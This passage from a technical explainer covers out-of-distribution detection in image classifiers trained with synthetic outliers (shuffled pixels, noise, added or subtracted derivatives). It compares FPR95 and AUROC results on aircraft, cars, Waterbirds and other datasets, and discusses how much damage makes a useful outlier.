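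A harder test uses unknown types from the same narrow category as the training images. Regmi trained classifiers on 90 types of aircraft and tested them on 10 others, then did the same with 150 types of car and 46 others. The networks started from ImageNet weights and used images of 448 × 448 pixels. All rows except the first use scores that compare an image's features with those of training images, because Regmi used these scores for the new method.

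| Training | Aircraft: FPR95 | Aircraft: AUROC | Cars: FPR95 | Cars: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 63.8% | 0.805 | 58.2% | 0.871 |
| Ordinary, feature comparison | 52.2% | 0.851 | 56.3% | 0.868 |
| Important pixels shuffled | 48.0% | 0.839 | 63.8% | 0.854 |
| Derivatives subtracted | 50.2% | 0.836 | 60.2% | 0.863 |
| Derivatives added, plain features | 55.2% | 0.887 | 54.9% | 0.902 |
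| Derivatives added, standardised features | 47.9% | 0.898 | 40.8% | 0.919 |

On aircraft, shuffling improved FPR95 by only about four points when the same score was used with and without it, which is not much more than the variation between runs, and AUROC was lower. The gain seems much larger when the comparison is with ordinary training and the confidence score. On cars, shuffling made both measures worse, though it still helped the car classifier detect unrelated photographs, lowering FPR95 from 8.4% to 2.1%. An unknown car has smooth paint and an intact shape, so training a network to give low confidence to scrambled pixels does not teach it to do the same for the car.

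Adding the derivatives worked much better than subtracting them, although both change the same pixels by the same amount. Regmi's explanation is that subtraction lowers the evidence for the correct class, so the network already has fairly low confidence on the resulting images and learns little from them.

In these tests, adding derivatives with plain features gave more than two-thirds of the total improvement in AUROC for both aircraft and cars. But it hardly changed FPR95 on cars and slightly worsened it on aircraft. FPR95 fell by a large amount only with standardised features.

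With larger photographs from a hundred ImageNet classes, adding derivatives lowered average FPR95 from 47.0% to 23.1% on three collections of varied images. On SSB-Hard, whose unfamiliar classes closely resemble the familiar ones, FPR95 fell only from 61.3% to 57.9%. Both comparisons use the same score with and without derivatives.

### Too little and too much damage

An outlier that still shows its object sets the two parts of the loss against each other, because one part rewards confidence in the correct class and the other penalises it. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the damaged images looks exactly like ordinary training images. For an image with an unambiguous label, the ideal confidence under the cross-entropy version is then

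$$q_y = \frac{1 + \lambda\varepsilon/K}{1+\lambda\varepsilon}.$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, this confidence is 0.92 if one in ten damaged images is indistinguishable from an ordinary one, and 0.55 if all of them are. The network would become less confident on familiar images without learning anything about unfamiliar ones.

How much damage turns a training image into an outlier depends on the classes. Ma and colleagues note that a mirrored photograph still shows the same object, while most mirrored digits are no longer valid digits. They therefore use flipped digits as outliers, except for digits such as 0 and 8 that look the same when flipped.

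Regmi tested different amounts of damage on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The test images show the same kinds of background without a bird, so a network that relies on the background will be wrongly confident. The ordinary network's FPR95 was 60.4% with confidence as the score. The results after outlier training, which use a different score, were:

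| Noise strength | FPR95 | Share of important pixels shuffled | FPR95 | Strength of added derivatives | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 77.4% | 5% | 13.2% | 10 | 35.7% |
| 0.05 | 36.5% | 10% | 14.8% | 30 | 17.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.9% | 20% | 20.9% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 100% | 45.2% | 300 | 17.9% |

Very weak noise was worse than no outliers. Shuffling every pixel also did badly because it destroyed the background, so the network could no longer learn from the outliers that water alone is not evidence of a water bird. The best result, 11.4%, came from adding derivatives whose strength fell from 300 to 30 during training. Early in training, the network has not yet learned which pixels matter, so weak changes may leave the bird intact. Regmi found no benefit from this schedule for fine-grained classes or ordinary test sets.

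Outliers can change abruptly from harmful to useful as the noise gets stronger. For a classifier of hair colour in photographs of faces, noise of strength 0.01 gave an FPR95 of 74% on unrelated photographs and an AUROC of 0.371, which is worse than guessing. At strength 0.05, FPR95 was 0.02%. But for CIFAR-100, 0.01 was the best of the four strengths tested, so a strength that works for one dataset may work badly for another. Choosing the strength requires some unfamiliar images for validation, even though training needs none.
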